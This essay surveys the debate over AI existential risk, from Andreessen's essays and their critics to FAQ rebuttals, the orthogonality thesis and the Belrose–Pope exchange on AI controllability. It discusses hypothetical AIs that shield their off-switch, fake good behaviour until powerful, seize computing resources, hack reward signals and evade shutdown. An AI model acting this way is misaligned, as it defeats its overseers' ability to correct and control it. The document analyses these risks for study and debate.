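Andreessen also suggests that some AI developers warn of catastrophe because it makes their work sound important, that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and that worry about AI has become an apocalypse cult. These claims about his opponents have no bearing on whether a misaligned AI could be dangerous. The remark about pay applies equally to Andreessen, whose firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to figures from The Information that TIME repeated. His point about the developers is better. If they say that AI could kill everyone and keep building it, that is some evidence that they don't believe it, but the evidence is weak because a person who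 expects a rival to build it anyway may see no contradiction.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) contains more accusation and less argument. It lists "existential risk", along with sustainability and tech ethics, among the names of what it calls a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. Andreessen thinks that people who accept such ideas are suffering from resentment, and he calls deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". That charge assumes the AI would be safe, so it leaves out the lives that a delay might save.

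Andreessen is more persuasive about the precautionary principle, which he blames for halting the spread of nuclear power. Burning fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power is a fair example of how caution about a dramatic danger can leave people with a less dramatic one that kills more of them.

### Patel on control

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen early in 2023, published *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* a week after the first essay. He mainly objects to the claim that you will completely control any system you build. He thinks this is obviously false and says that a hacker like Andreessen should know it.

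Patel supports this with two examples. The scientists who built the Chernobyl reactor didn't want it to melt down, and the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology didn't want to release a pandemic. Chernobyl is the better example because the reactor had no desires and people built, owned and ran it, yet it exploded. One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that operator error caused the meltdown. That hardly helps Andreessen's case, because the operators were among the people who were supposed to be in control. The Wuhan example is weaker because it assumes a lab leak, and scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19.

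The accidents show that something without wants can escape its makers' control. But they don't show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, since humanity survived both. Patel therefore also needs to claim that AI is potentially more powerful than any human. Another reader answered that Andreessen promises only to augment human intelligence. He does say that, but he also imagines AI replacing all existing human labour, expects it to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and calls it a universal problem solver in the manifesto. Patel can therefore base the claim about power on Andreessen's own predictions.

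Another gap in the comparison is that a melting reactor isn't trying to do anything, while the misalignment argument is about a system that competently pursues the wrong goal and may hide what it is doing. An optimist could agree that all software sometimes fails and still think that its failures will be clumsy, visible and easy to repair.

Andreessen and his critic both use nuclear power as an example, and both can be right. Chernobyl shows that builders can lose control of a technology, and Andreessen argues that fear of such accidents did more harm than the accidents. Engineers could learn from Chernobyl because most of the world survived it. The disagreement about AI is over whether a first serious failure would leave anyone able to fix the second.

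Patel accepts that it would be harmful for China to develop advanced AI first, but says much of the harm would arise because China would probably give no thought to alignment. If so, winning the race by neglecting alignment would create much of the same danger. A reader replied that China has more reason than anyone to solve alignment, because its government wants AI that enforces its political agenda. Patel's answer doesn't cover this harm, since an AI that perfectly obeys an authoritarian government isn't misaligned by its developers' standards, yet it is exactly what Andreessen fears.

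Some commenters thought that control was the wrong question because AI could do enormous damage even if every system did as its owner asked. One gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which somebody could use to design a bioweapon even though its makers didn't intend that. The same commenter compared AI to the atomic bomb, since leaders who control their own bombs still can't stop others from using theirs and have to follow the strategy that the weapon creates. Andreessen's argument that AI has no wants doesn't address this risk, though his proposals for defensive AI are meant to.

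### Can something have goals if it isn't alive?

In Point Nine's reply, an investor in the same industry as Andreessen agrees with everything he says about AI's benefits. The investor complains that Andreessen psychoanalyses worried people, who include scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and says almost nothing about the problem itself. The investor also jokes that Andreessen's sentence about AI not being alive could win a prize for packing in the most questionable assumptions.

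The Society Library, which maps public debates, organised a more laborious reply. At a hackathon in San Francisco, it gave volunteers a spreadsheet of the essay's 320 sentences and 128 summarised claims, and invited them to support, refute or refine any entry. One volunteer, Ross Dawson, describes the exercise in *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article*. On first reading he had agreed with almost everything but was still unconvinced. Working through the text, he noticed that Andreessen argues most thoroughly for points that aren't central and merely asserts the central ones. He replied to the famous sentence that an AI with no will of its own might still act against human interests, and that whether it is alive has no direct bearing on whether it could kill us. The spreadsheet's drawback is that it gives a remark about Tesla's pricing as much space as the claim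 that AI has no goals.

Dawson is right because "want" has two meanings. It can refer to a feeling, such as hunger or longing, or it can describe behaviour. In this second, weaker sense, a system wants a result if it steers towards it and changes its route when something gets in the way. For example, a satnav finds another way to the same address when a road is closed, although it feels no longing to arrive.

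The satnav's user chooses the address. A system that learns can pick up goals that nobody typed in, roughly as follows:

1. Developers start with a model that has a huge number of adjustable weights.
2. They let it attempt a task many times and score each attempt.
3. An algorithm changes the weights slightly, so that behaviour which scored well becomes more likely.
4. They repeat this until the scores stop improving.

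In a hypothetical example, developers train an office robot by giving it one point for each parcel it delivers. In one delivery out of ten, somebody switches it off halfway. A version of the robot that does nothing about the switch averages 0.9 points, while a version that happens to keep the switch out of people's reach averages 1.0, so training favours the second. Staying on has become an instrumental goal, even though nobody told the robot to stay on and it doesn't fear being off. The developers can deduct points for dodging the switch, which works if they notice the dodging and the robot behaves the same way when they aren't watching.

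One of Patel's readers gave Andreessen a similar but looser argument. The reader wrote that language models have a goal because developers train them to minimise a loss function (a measure of their errors), and that this might give rise to other goals, possibly including killing you. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, but it doesn't follow that the model itself aims at a low loss. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. Similarly, a trained system might end up aiming at something related to the loss, at something quite different, or at nothing consistent.

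Andreessen has a point that AI is not trained in a struggle for survival, so there is no reason to expect it to start with an animal's instinct for self-preservation. But he treats evolution as the only process that can produce purposeful behaviour, when even very simple processes can produce things that look designed. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*, published in the Los Angeles Review of Books, a Google researcher describes starting with thousands of random strings of code that did nothing and watching functional code emerge from them.

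Andreessen's defenders have better arguments than the argument that AI isn't alive. One commenter on Patel's reply said that AI programs run statistical models, and that imagining one that escapes our control doesn't show that anybody is close to building it. The commenter compared regulating AI on that basis to regulating lasers in case someone makes one that burns through the earth's core. A second reader said that we would regulate such a laser if most leading experts thought it a likely danger. The first called this an appeal to authority and asked about the experts who disagree. Another commenter argued that expecting bigger language models to become AGI is like expecting faster cars to turn into supersonic jets.

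The most technical version appeared in a comment on a different reply, an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz. The commenter argued that systems learn instrumental goals only if their training leaves them a great deal of freedom in how to act, and that such AI was nearly useless in practice. This is a much better objection than Andreessen's, since it addresses how the parcel robot learned to dodge its switch, but it is weaker now. Andreessen's own firm celebrates AI agents, which choose their own steps through long tasks, and a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) counts coding agents among today's breakthroughs. An agent's freedom of action doesn't prove that it has dangerous goals, but optimists can no longer rely on useful AI lacking that freedom.

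### Mowshowitz's offer of a trade

In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), the blogger Mowshowitz tries to explain why Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he considers highly intelligent and well-meaning, answered warnings about extinction with what he thought were bizarrely poor arguments. His theory is that they don't believe the public can handle nuance. He thinks they see a single dial that sets how much our civilisation permits people to build, from housing to power stations to AI. In their view, any talk of AI's dangers turns the dial down for everything, so they promote progress loudly and don't worry much about whether each argument is sound.

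He thinks this is partly true. His example is COVID-19, when one side always wanted more restrictions, the other always wanted fewer, and hardly anyone asked which measures worked. But he notes that advice on masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings improved over time because some people kept insisting on the details. He agrees with Andreessen about which way to turn the dial. If there were only one dial, he would turn it all the way up and accept the risk from AI, because a prosperous and hopeful society would also make better decisions about AI. He would much rather have two dials, one for AI and one for everything else.

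So he proposes a trade. Optimists would stop using arguments as weapons and openly discuss how true the theory is and what would improve humanity's chances. People worried about extinction might put more effort into private, targeted measures and recruit outside the mainstream, perhaps in return for the optimists' private support.

Mowshowitz addresses one of Andreessen's objections by conceding that new AI rules may favour insiders and do nothing about the real danger. He doesn't address the others. Instead, he assumes the arguments are bad and explains why clever people make them. Andreessen does the same when he talks about cults, though Mowshowitz is far kinder. If Andreessen sincerely believes that a machine can't have goals, the trade offers him nothing. He needs a reason to think otherwise, such as the parcel robot example.

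Readers also doubted the theory. One asked how it could fit a NIMBY, someone who opposes new building near their own home, and suggested that Andreessen takes positions that attract startups and investors to his fund. Another agreed that a dial might exist but saw no sense in cheering for AGI, arguing that delaying it makes a good outcome more likely. Mowshowitz asked to be told if he was wrong and said he would welcome a similar attempt by optimists to explain his side.

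### Who else replied, and what Andreessen did next

Working safety researchers seem to have written very little that directly answers either essay. *Eliciting responses to Marc Andreessen's Why AI Will Save the World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for replies because the essay was spreading quickly, helped by Andreessen's 1.2 million Twitter followers. *Why AI may not save the world*, a quote-by-quote reply on the forum LessWrong, is by a private-equity investor who disclaims any expertise in AI. The technology newsletter Disconnect ran a critic's piece arguing that Andreessen's firm had promoted crypto and needed a new story after the crypto crash.

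The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied to the second essay in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* He admired Andreessen's optimism, but complained that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees, and has no respect for data. These criticisms concern how Andreessen argues and don't address whether AI could cause human extinction.

A commenter on Patel's reply, who claims to do technical work in AI safety, suggests one reason for researchers' silence. The commenter calls Andreessen a "deeply unserious thinker" on everything except investing and thinks nobody should bother engaging with him. Ignoring him may be a sensible way for researchers to save time, but it also meant that podcasters, bloggers and investors gave most of the replies to an essay whose author wanted to influence Washington.

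Andreessen doesn't appear to have answered any of these replies in writing. He blocked Patel on Twitter. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki attributes the block to Patel's criticism of the manifesto, but Patel published his reply four months before the manifesto, and a reader commenting on that reply regretted how quickly Andreessen had blocked Patel.

Andreessen preferred to discuss his views in conversation. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) covers his podcast appearances with Ben Thompson, Lex Fridman and Sam Harris. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, Thompson says he generally shares Andreessen's view of AI but tried to get him to develop some of the arguments. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, also took listeners' questions about the manifesto in *The Techno-Optimist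 Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023).

Andreessen's firm, a16z, reissued that conversation in January 2026 along with its *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which he calls fears of existential catastrophe misplaced. In Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, posted in May, he still expects AI's effects to be overwhelmingly positive and describes it more as a way to augment people's thinking than as a replacement for them.

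By April 2026, Andreessen was also arguing that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world contains eight billion people with messy lives. In 2023 he had expected AI to accelerate very quickly if we let it. The newer argument is a decent reason to expect jobs and industries to change slowly. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because one company running a dangerous system, or one thief with a copy, would be enough to cause one. The nearest thing to a written reply is the AI Futures Project's response to "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that also relies on slow adoption.

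## FAQ collections and numbered rebuttals

Andreessen's critics were answering his own words, but whoever writes an FAQ usually writes the questions as well as the answers. The writer chooses which objections to include and how strongly to word them, and normally has the last word. An FAQ can therefore look thorough and still omit the best objection.

### Five collections

In his *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander partly makes up for having the last word by giving his imaginary reader follow-up questions. The reader suggests switching the AI off, testing it while it is weak, giving it rules, and telling it to work out what we want, and Alexander finds a flaw in each idea. He argues that testing may fail because an AI that wants power has good reason to behave well until it has enough. When the reader suggests an AI that follows what people want now, before it has had a chance to manipulate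 them, Alexander answers "Maybe", but worries that the plan has hidden loopholes and would be hard to write in code. He also worries that if the plan worked, an AI that did whatever Google's chief executive wanted would give one person enormous power.

But this reader asks only what Alexander thinks of asking. To show how quickly AI might improve, Alexander imagines one that makes a breakthrough in AI research every nine days and becomes 10% faster with each. The waits shrink by about a tenth each time, so they add up to

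9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days

and by the end of March the AI is making a breakthrough every second. The reader then asks whether this is just following an exponential trend off a cliff. Alexander agrees that it might be, but points out that some absurd-looking trends, such as the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, have continued. A tougher reader would have asked why every breakthrough should help as much as the last one. If each gain is half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the AI ends up only about a fifth faster than it started, however long it works.

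Alexander also takes Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars literally. He starts with 100 colonists, doubles their number every twenty years, and says that they reach three quarters of the planet's limit of 10 billion after 458 years and the limit only six years later. These dates fit a limit of one billion, and with 10 billion they would be about 523 and 531 years. His point still holds, since eight years is also too short to solve a planet's population problem, but it depends on AI growing as steadily as his colonists do.

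Gray had less freedom when he wrote MIRI's reply, because Cegłowski had already chosen the objections. Gray paraphrases each of the 22 in a few sentences and then answers it. He sorts them into eleven inside-view arguments, about whether the reasoning on superintelligence is correct, and eleven outside-view arguments, about what other ideas it resembles and how it affects the people who believe it. Gray points out that anyone relying on outside-view arguments would have dismissed the crop scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives.

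Several of Cegłowski's inside-view arguments are about animals. He argues, for instance, that Stephen Hawking was much cleverer than a cat but couldn't have forced one to do anything. Gray answers that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in its carrier, and that people are easier to persuade, pay or blackmail than cats are. This is a good answer to the idea that software is harmless without a body.

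Gray is less convincing about childhood. Cegłowski says that children need years of contact with the world before they become intelligent. Gray replies that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 appointments, roughly what Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A year of NHS data would therefore give a machine about 50,000 years of medical experience. But the machine would be reading about other doctors' decisions, whereas a child learns by doing things and seeing what happens.

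Cegłowski's best objection may be that people who can't build a secure webcam have no hope of coding perfect ethics into a superintelligence at the first attempt. Gray agrees, and says this is a good reason not to try to code perfect ethics. He wants researchers to work on AI that does limited tasks, accepts correction and tolerates mistakes in its design. That is a sensible change of plan, though a pessimist would expect bugs in those safeguards too. Gray ends by saying he and Cegłowski would need a longer exchange to agree on a list of cruxes.

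Grace and Young's list of ten arguments for existential risk from AI includes counterarguments but doesn't answer them. One counterargument is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so proponents need to explain why corporations aren't an existential risk. When Grace and Young posted the list for discussion, one reader replied that some corporations would be an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. Another reader, who belonged to a community that promotes the arguments, found the counterarguments consistently bad and suspected that Grace and Young hadn't been talking to good critics.

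AISafety.info is the largest collection. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started it as an interactive FAQ. According to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, it had 280 answers online at that point and hundreds more in draft. Paid editors and volunteers write the answers, and the project had received about $100,000 in grants to pay for the writing. It aims to be a single resource for all audiences, including beginners, who need the simplest explanation, doubters, who need an answer to the strongest objection, and people who want to do research. One of the first visitors complained that the opening statement that AI systems are growing "increasingly capable" would leave newcomers asking what the systems were capable of. The team replied that it had to balance filling gaps in the argument against length.

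The newest collection accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In *Resources for Introduction*, they explain that each chapter has a web page answering common questions, and they invite readers to submit objections they missed. They still decide which questions to answer and how to word them, and they leave some of the most basic ones to the printed book. According to *Resources for Chapter 1*, these include whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether there is a practical ceiling on intelligence, so someone who doubts the first step of the argument needs the book to read the reply.

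### Would a clever machine pursue a stupid goal?

One popular objection is that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would be too clever to do something as stupid as turn the world into paperclips. People who say this may mean that the machine would understand what its makers really wanted, or that it would see that its goal was pointless and choose a better one.

Alexander answers the point about understanding with the example of an AI told to cure cancer that decides to kill everyone, since dead people don't get cancer. He agrees that a superintelligence would know we'd hate this, but says the knowledge makes no difference because its instructions are to cure cancer, not to do so in a way people will like. He again compares this to contraception, which people use even though they know why evolution gave them a sex drive. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't a superintelligence be smart enough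 to avoid misunderstanding our instructions?* gives the same answer in similar words.

The distinction between knowing and caring is sound, but Alexander's description of how the AI gets its goal is weak. He pictures a programmer typing a command that a computer then follows literally. Developers don't build today's chatbots that way. They first train them on enormous amounts of human writing, then train them further to be helpful. Later editor's notes on the page update its remarks about AI's abilities but not this explanation, which dates from 2016.

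*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues against the comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. An AI learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early in its training, so developers can try to make it care about them. This doesn't guarantee that the AI will care about honesty, but it makes that more likely. Alexander's imagined reader never raises this point.

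Gray disputes the idea that an AI would reject a pointless goal. When Cegłowski suggests that complex minds have complex motives, Gray replies that a corporation can organise thousands of people around the simple goal of maximising its value. He then imagines an AI that has to choose between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory, and that judges each plan by how many paperclips it would produce. It will choose the factory, however well someone argues for poetry. The corporation is a good example of a simple goal producing complicated behaviour, but a poor example of a mind that cares about nothing else, since its staff also care about their families, act on their consciences and fear prison.

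Cegłowski also remembers a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*, and suggests that a brilliant AI might be just as unambitious. Gray takes this as a hint that we might design AI with limited ambitions, but he doesn't expect it to happen by default. Companies have no commercial reason to build a lazy machine, and he says maximising is easier to specify than laziness.

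An example of Alexander's shows that an AI's incentive to seize resources depends on whether its goal is limited. He imagines an AI with one year to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. On its own computer it will calculate a trillion. If it spends the first month seizing a computer 200 times faster, it will calculate about 183 trillion in the other eleven. Even if a failed attempt meant calculating no digits, an AI that maximised the expected number would try whenever its chance of success was above roughly 0.55%. An AI that only had to find the first hundred digits would gain nothing by trying. So a sceptic can accept Gray's whole argument about paperclips and still hope that useful systems will have limited goals.

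Yudkowsky and Soares give the most careful answer in *Orthogonality*, a page of their supplement. It runs as follows:

1. Imagine someone who has to make tiny titanium cubes to earn enough money to feed a family. They may find the cubes boring, but they will work out how to make them and won't stop.
2. So a mind can have all the skill needed to make cubes without thinking that cubes matter.
3. Another mind could have the same skill, but with the calculation of what produces most cubes directly controlling its actions.
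4. Such a mind would never decide that cubes were a waste of time, because it doesn't choose its actions by asking what is worthwhile.

They add that the AI could get full marks in an ethics exam because it would know which action was most moral, just as an alien with no sense of humour might learn to predict which jokes make us laugh.

This leaves the sceptic little room to argue that intelligence alone would correct a stupid goal. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects that if knowledge doesn't improve anyone's goals, we can't regard education as a way of making people better. Yudkowsky and Soares have a reasonable answer to this too. Arguments can change people's values because people already care about having good values, but the cube-maker has no such concern, so arguments can't change its goal in the same way.

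Yudkowsky and Soares's argument defends the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. This proves less than readers may assume, because the thesis is only about which designs are possible, as Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains. AISafety.info's *What is the orthogonality thesis?* adds that it doesn't imply that misaligned superintelligence is likely or that alignment is difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the thesis doesn't show how easy any particular goal is to instil. They address that in a different chapter of their book, arguing that training tends to produce weird goals that nobody intended.

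*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that defenders of the thesis tend to shift from claiming something is possible to claiming it is likely, and that the name encourages this because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a genius devoted to paperclips could exist, but denies that realistic training and competition would produce one. Similarly, a chess program that plays brilliantly but always resigns on Thursdays could presumably exist, but nobody expects to get one by training a program to win.

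The AI researcher Richard Loosemore makes another good objection in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. In some of the stories, an AI tries to make people happy and ends up keeping them in jars, with their brains rewired to enjoy it. Loosemore finds it inconsistent that an AI clever enough to be unstoppable would believe this is what benevolence means. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about cubes doesn't answer him, because their cube-maker isn't mistaken about anything. Alexander would say that the AI knows this isn't benevolence and doesn't care. He then has to explain why training gave the AI a crude goal when it understood a better one, and his answer relies on the typed command. The parcel robot in the discussion of Andreessen's essays is a better reply to Loosemore, because its developers reward it for deliveries and it learns to protect its switch as a side effect.

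### Reconstructing the popular arguments

Swoboda and colleagues try to word the objections better than the objectors did. They think the shortage of academic work on the sceptics' side is bad for the debate, because the sceptics' reasoning is never tested in journals or academic replies. They don't explain the shortage, though one likely reason is that academics seldom write long papers about a danger they consider far-fetched. To help fill the gap, Swoboda and colleagues rebuild what they take to be the three most popular arguments as numbered premises and examine each one.

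The distraction argument claims that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does now, by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy, and turning companies and politicians toward the future. The rebuttal examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the rebuttal treats ChatGPT as a simpler explanation. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. The rebuttal concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, but accepts that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do nothing about extinction.

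This is useful evidence on a question that Bengio answered only with an analogy. But their version makes things harder for the critics than necessary by listing four effects together, when someone worried about distraction needs only one of them to be real and important.

According to the human frailty argument, AI can threaten our existence only through human failings such as greed, carelessness and malice, and because we already have good reasons to guard against these, we have little need to study scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that disasters might also arise when somebody combines the results of researchers who each worked separately and responsibly. A defender could call that carelessness too. But if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, the argument shows only that we should prevent disasters, and we may need to study the extreme scenarios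 to find out how.

The checkpoints argument is that people will have many chances to stop AI before it can kill everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, we shouldn't build one. Others say that we can refuse to give an AI control of weapons, or switch it off, and that it will depend on us for electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues think that any chances after superintelligence exists are nearly useless, because it could hack, manipulate people, copy itself and prepare for any attempt to switch it off. Refusing to build a dangerous system is more promising, but only if we recognise the danger in advance and everybody agrees not to build it. No leading lab joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. One of Swoboda's colleagues on the paper works for that institute, which may have influenced the choice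 of arguments but doesn't affect their logic.

The paper too quickly dismisses the point that a superintelligence would depend on people. It might well trick people into running its power stations, or pay them to, but it would then have a strong reason to keep them alive. Since the paper restricts existential risk to extinction, this is a real objection to part of its case, at least until machines can maintain themselves. The objection does not address the risk of a permanent loss of control.

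More surprisingly, none of the three reconstructions deals with the objection about stupid goals, although the paper's introduction quotes Melanie Mitchell's remark about human values. The objection is also the subject of a rare scholarly exception that Swoboda and colleagues mention, a 2022 paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Müller and Cannon argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the prediction of superintelligence, the word means general intelligence, which would include the ability to think about one's goals. In the claim that any goal is compatible with intelligence, it means only skill at finding the means to an end.

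Cegłowski had complained in general terms about arguments that change the meaning of a word halfway through, and Gray replied that he knew of no case where Bostrom had done so. Müller and Cannon make a specific charge of this kind. A defender can answer that skill at finding means to an end is dangerous enough for both steps of the argument, since defeating people is a matter of planning. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that their cube-maker can think about its goals and sees no reason to change them. Either way, the sceptic has made a precise claim that needs an answer, which is rare in an FAQ.

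### Weak objections and too many arguments

Even sympathetic readers complain that these lists mostly answer easy objections. One commenter on Alexander's FAQ asked for an additional question about why very smart people in high places think there is no problem. Another wondered why nobody had written a good replacement for such an old text, and whether it was because the case is weak. A third replied that there are many newer introductions. The second commenter agreed, but said that most of them repeat the same points and that a better FAQ should cover the objections people still have after reading the others.

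An FAQ can include weak objections without being dishonest, because writers hear the common objections most often and these tend to be simple. A beginner who thinks we can just unplug the computer deserves an answer, and most FAQs are for beginners. But it is a mistake to treat success against those objections as success against the best critics. Yudkowsky and Soares could correct some of this by publishing the strongest submitted objections in the critics' own words, along with the critics' responses to the answers.

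In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo reports that people at a conference on the subject gave at least six distinct reasons for thinking it important. These included machines that single-mindedly maximise something, training that instils the wrong goal, competition that gradually hands power to AI, the unreliability of human values, misuse, and the size of AI's likely effects. More arguments normally make a conclusion more probable, but Ngo thinks their quality matters much more than their number, and that their variety is weak evidence against their quality. If a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, its members may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe.

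Overlap between the arguments makes the problem worse. Suppose a reader starts with 1% confidence in a conclusion and meets ten arguments, each of which should double the odds. If the ten are independent, the odds rise about a thousandfold and the reader should end up about 91% confident. If they are one argument in ten forms, the odds only double and the reader should end up about 2% confident. Grace and Young acknowledge that their ten arguments often don't rest on independent scenarios or evidence, so readers shouldn't simply add them up. Cegłowski's 22 criticisms also overlap, since many are ways of saying that the believers are strange.

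Ngo also gives a good reason not to take his own worry too far. In the 1930s, somebody could have feared nuclear weapons because people might use them deliberately, set them off by accident, start an uncontrollable chain reaction or destabilise politics. At least one of these reasons was mistaken, but the fear was justified. He thinks the variety of arguments for AI risk mainly shows that AI safety researchers were still confused about the problem.

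The main reason for concern changed between the collections. In 2016 Alexander mainly feared a machine that follows a typed command too literally. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were mainly worried about goals that training produces by accident. Developers now build AI very differently, so the argument had to change, and the newer one fits current systems much better. Still, anyone worried by the older argument should have become somewhat less worried when it stopped describing real systems, until the newer argument persuaded them on its own merits.

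## Exchanges in which the optimists wrote back

FAQ writers who misread an objection may never find out, because the objector has no chance to correct them. In three exchanges since 2023, the optimists had that chance. Two pairs, the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published essays and responded to the long replies they received. In the third exchange, the founders of the company Mechanize replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and other people then answered them.

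### Can developers control what they can inspect?

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents can't see inside a child's brain or edit it, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most people still grow up fairly decent. Developers can read and change every weight in a neural network, so they should do much better.

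They make the changes with a procedure called gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out how fast the network's error would rise if that weight rose (the gradient), and then sets

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights at once, over and over. Natural selection could shape a human brain only by favouring some genes over others, and the genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while an adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections. Belrose and Pope conclude that an AI would struggle to keep up a secret plan to murder people, because gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry the plan needed and reuse the parts for something useful.

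Gradient descent works well against a plan that does nothing for the AI during training, but less well against a bad habit that raises the score. When the parcel robot learned to keep people away from its switch, gradient descent was strengthening that habit. Access to every weight helps only if somebody knows which ones to change.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepts that developers can see and adjust everything inside a model. But he argues that a satisfying explanation of why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work, whereas an aeroplane's designers could usually explain an odd tilt quickly. The researcher Kaj Sotala thought that tools for answering such questions might arrive in less than a decade.

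Byrnes mainly objects that Belrose and Pope treat the properties of today's language models as evidence about all future AI. He expects the most powerful systems to work more like brains, with desires that are separate from their predictions and weights that keep changing as they think. He lists several claims that he thinks would not apply to such systems. Belrose replied in a comment under his post.

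| Belrose and Pope's claim | Byrnes's objection | Belrose's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers control everything the AI sees and reads | A person can lie in bed staring into space and work out something new about string theory | Developers can cut the reasoning short, make the AI explain itself in plain language, or restore an earlier version |
| Gradient descent removes hidden plans | A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it | There is no reason to expect the brain's reward system to erase every secret desire |
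| Developers can reset the AI and repeat experiments exactly | An AI that learns as it works has changed once it reads the morning newspaper, so earlier results are open to question | Developers can include the learning in their experiments |

Byrnes made the larger concession. He wrote that if future AI is trained in basically the same way as today's language models, many of the optimistic claims seem "pretty plausible" to him, though so do many pessimistic ones. He asked Belrose and Pope to agree in advance to disavow their essay if powerful AI turned out to need a different kind of training. Belrose refused and "flatly" denied that the arguments depend on AGI resembling a language model. She thinks they hold wherever developers directly optimise the network's weights.

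Byrnes wanted the disavowal because he feared that someone would decide language models are safe, combine one with open-ended trial-and-error learning, and assume the result is safe too. This scenario has become less hypothetical because developers have used far more trial-and-error training on language models since 2023.

The newspaper example was a poor choice. Sotala replied that someone who had spent a year watching his brain would still understand him after he read the news. Byrnes agreed that the newspaper would probably be harmless, and said the better question was whether a person's values can change over several years. He expects companies to deploy AI generalists that learn each job as they go, as a startup founder must, so that no standard test could cover what each copy became. Belrose's proposal to include learning in the tests only partly answers this objection, because a few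 weeks in a laboratory can't reproduce years at work. Developers could also keep testing an AI after deployment, but they would have to notice a change in its values before it had a reason to hide the change.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Belrose and Pope that developers have advantages over parents and that evolution is a misleading comparison in many respects. He was also very optimistic about systems not much smarter than people, but for much smarter ones he shared Bengio's worry about training on human ratings. Suppose an AI gets its reward when someone presses a thumbs-up button, which people do only when they are happy. The AI could learn to value either happy people or pressed buttons, and it would be rewarded the same either way during training. The difference would matter once the AI could press the button itself.

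Belrose and Pope extend their argument to superhuman AI because they think each generation of controllable systems can help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, accepted this if each generation can align its successor. The argument may fail if people only contain and monitor an AI while using its work, because the AI could behave well until the work became too hard for anyone to check. Marks thought this was probably his most important disagreement with the optimists.

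Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten handovers from one generation to the next, and any failure is catastrophic. If each handover succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 90%. For the total risk to stay below the estimated 1%, each handover would have to fail less than about once in a thousand times. Greenblatt thought that even systems with exactly human abilities might carry a 15% risk, because companies would run huge numbers of them at high speed.

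Byrnes also argued that an easy technical solution might not save us, because some people wouldn't use it. They might want money, victory in a war or a famous result, think it unethical to build only subservient machines, or be curious about what would happen. Belrose's comment doesn't address this. That is a serious gap in the case for 1%, because the estimate has to include the risk from careless and reckless developers as well as competent ones.

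### Normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the essay treats AI as something like electricity, in contrast to visions of it as a separate species. The two computer scientists argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene even if laboratories move fast. They think audits, monitoring and ordinary security can keep AI under control without a solution to alignment.

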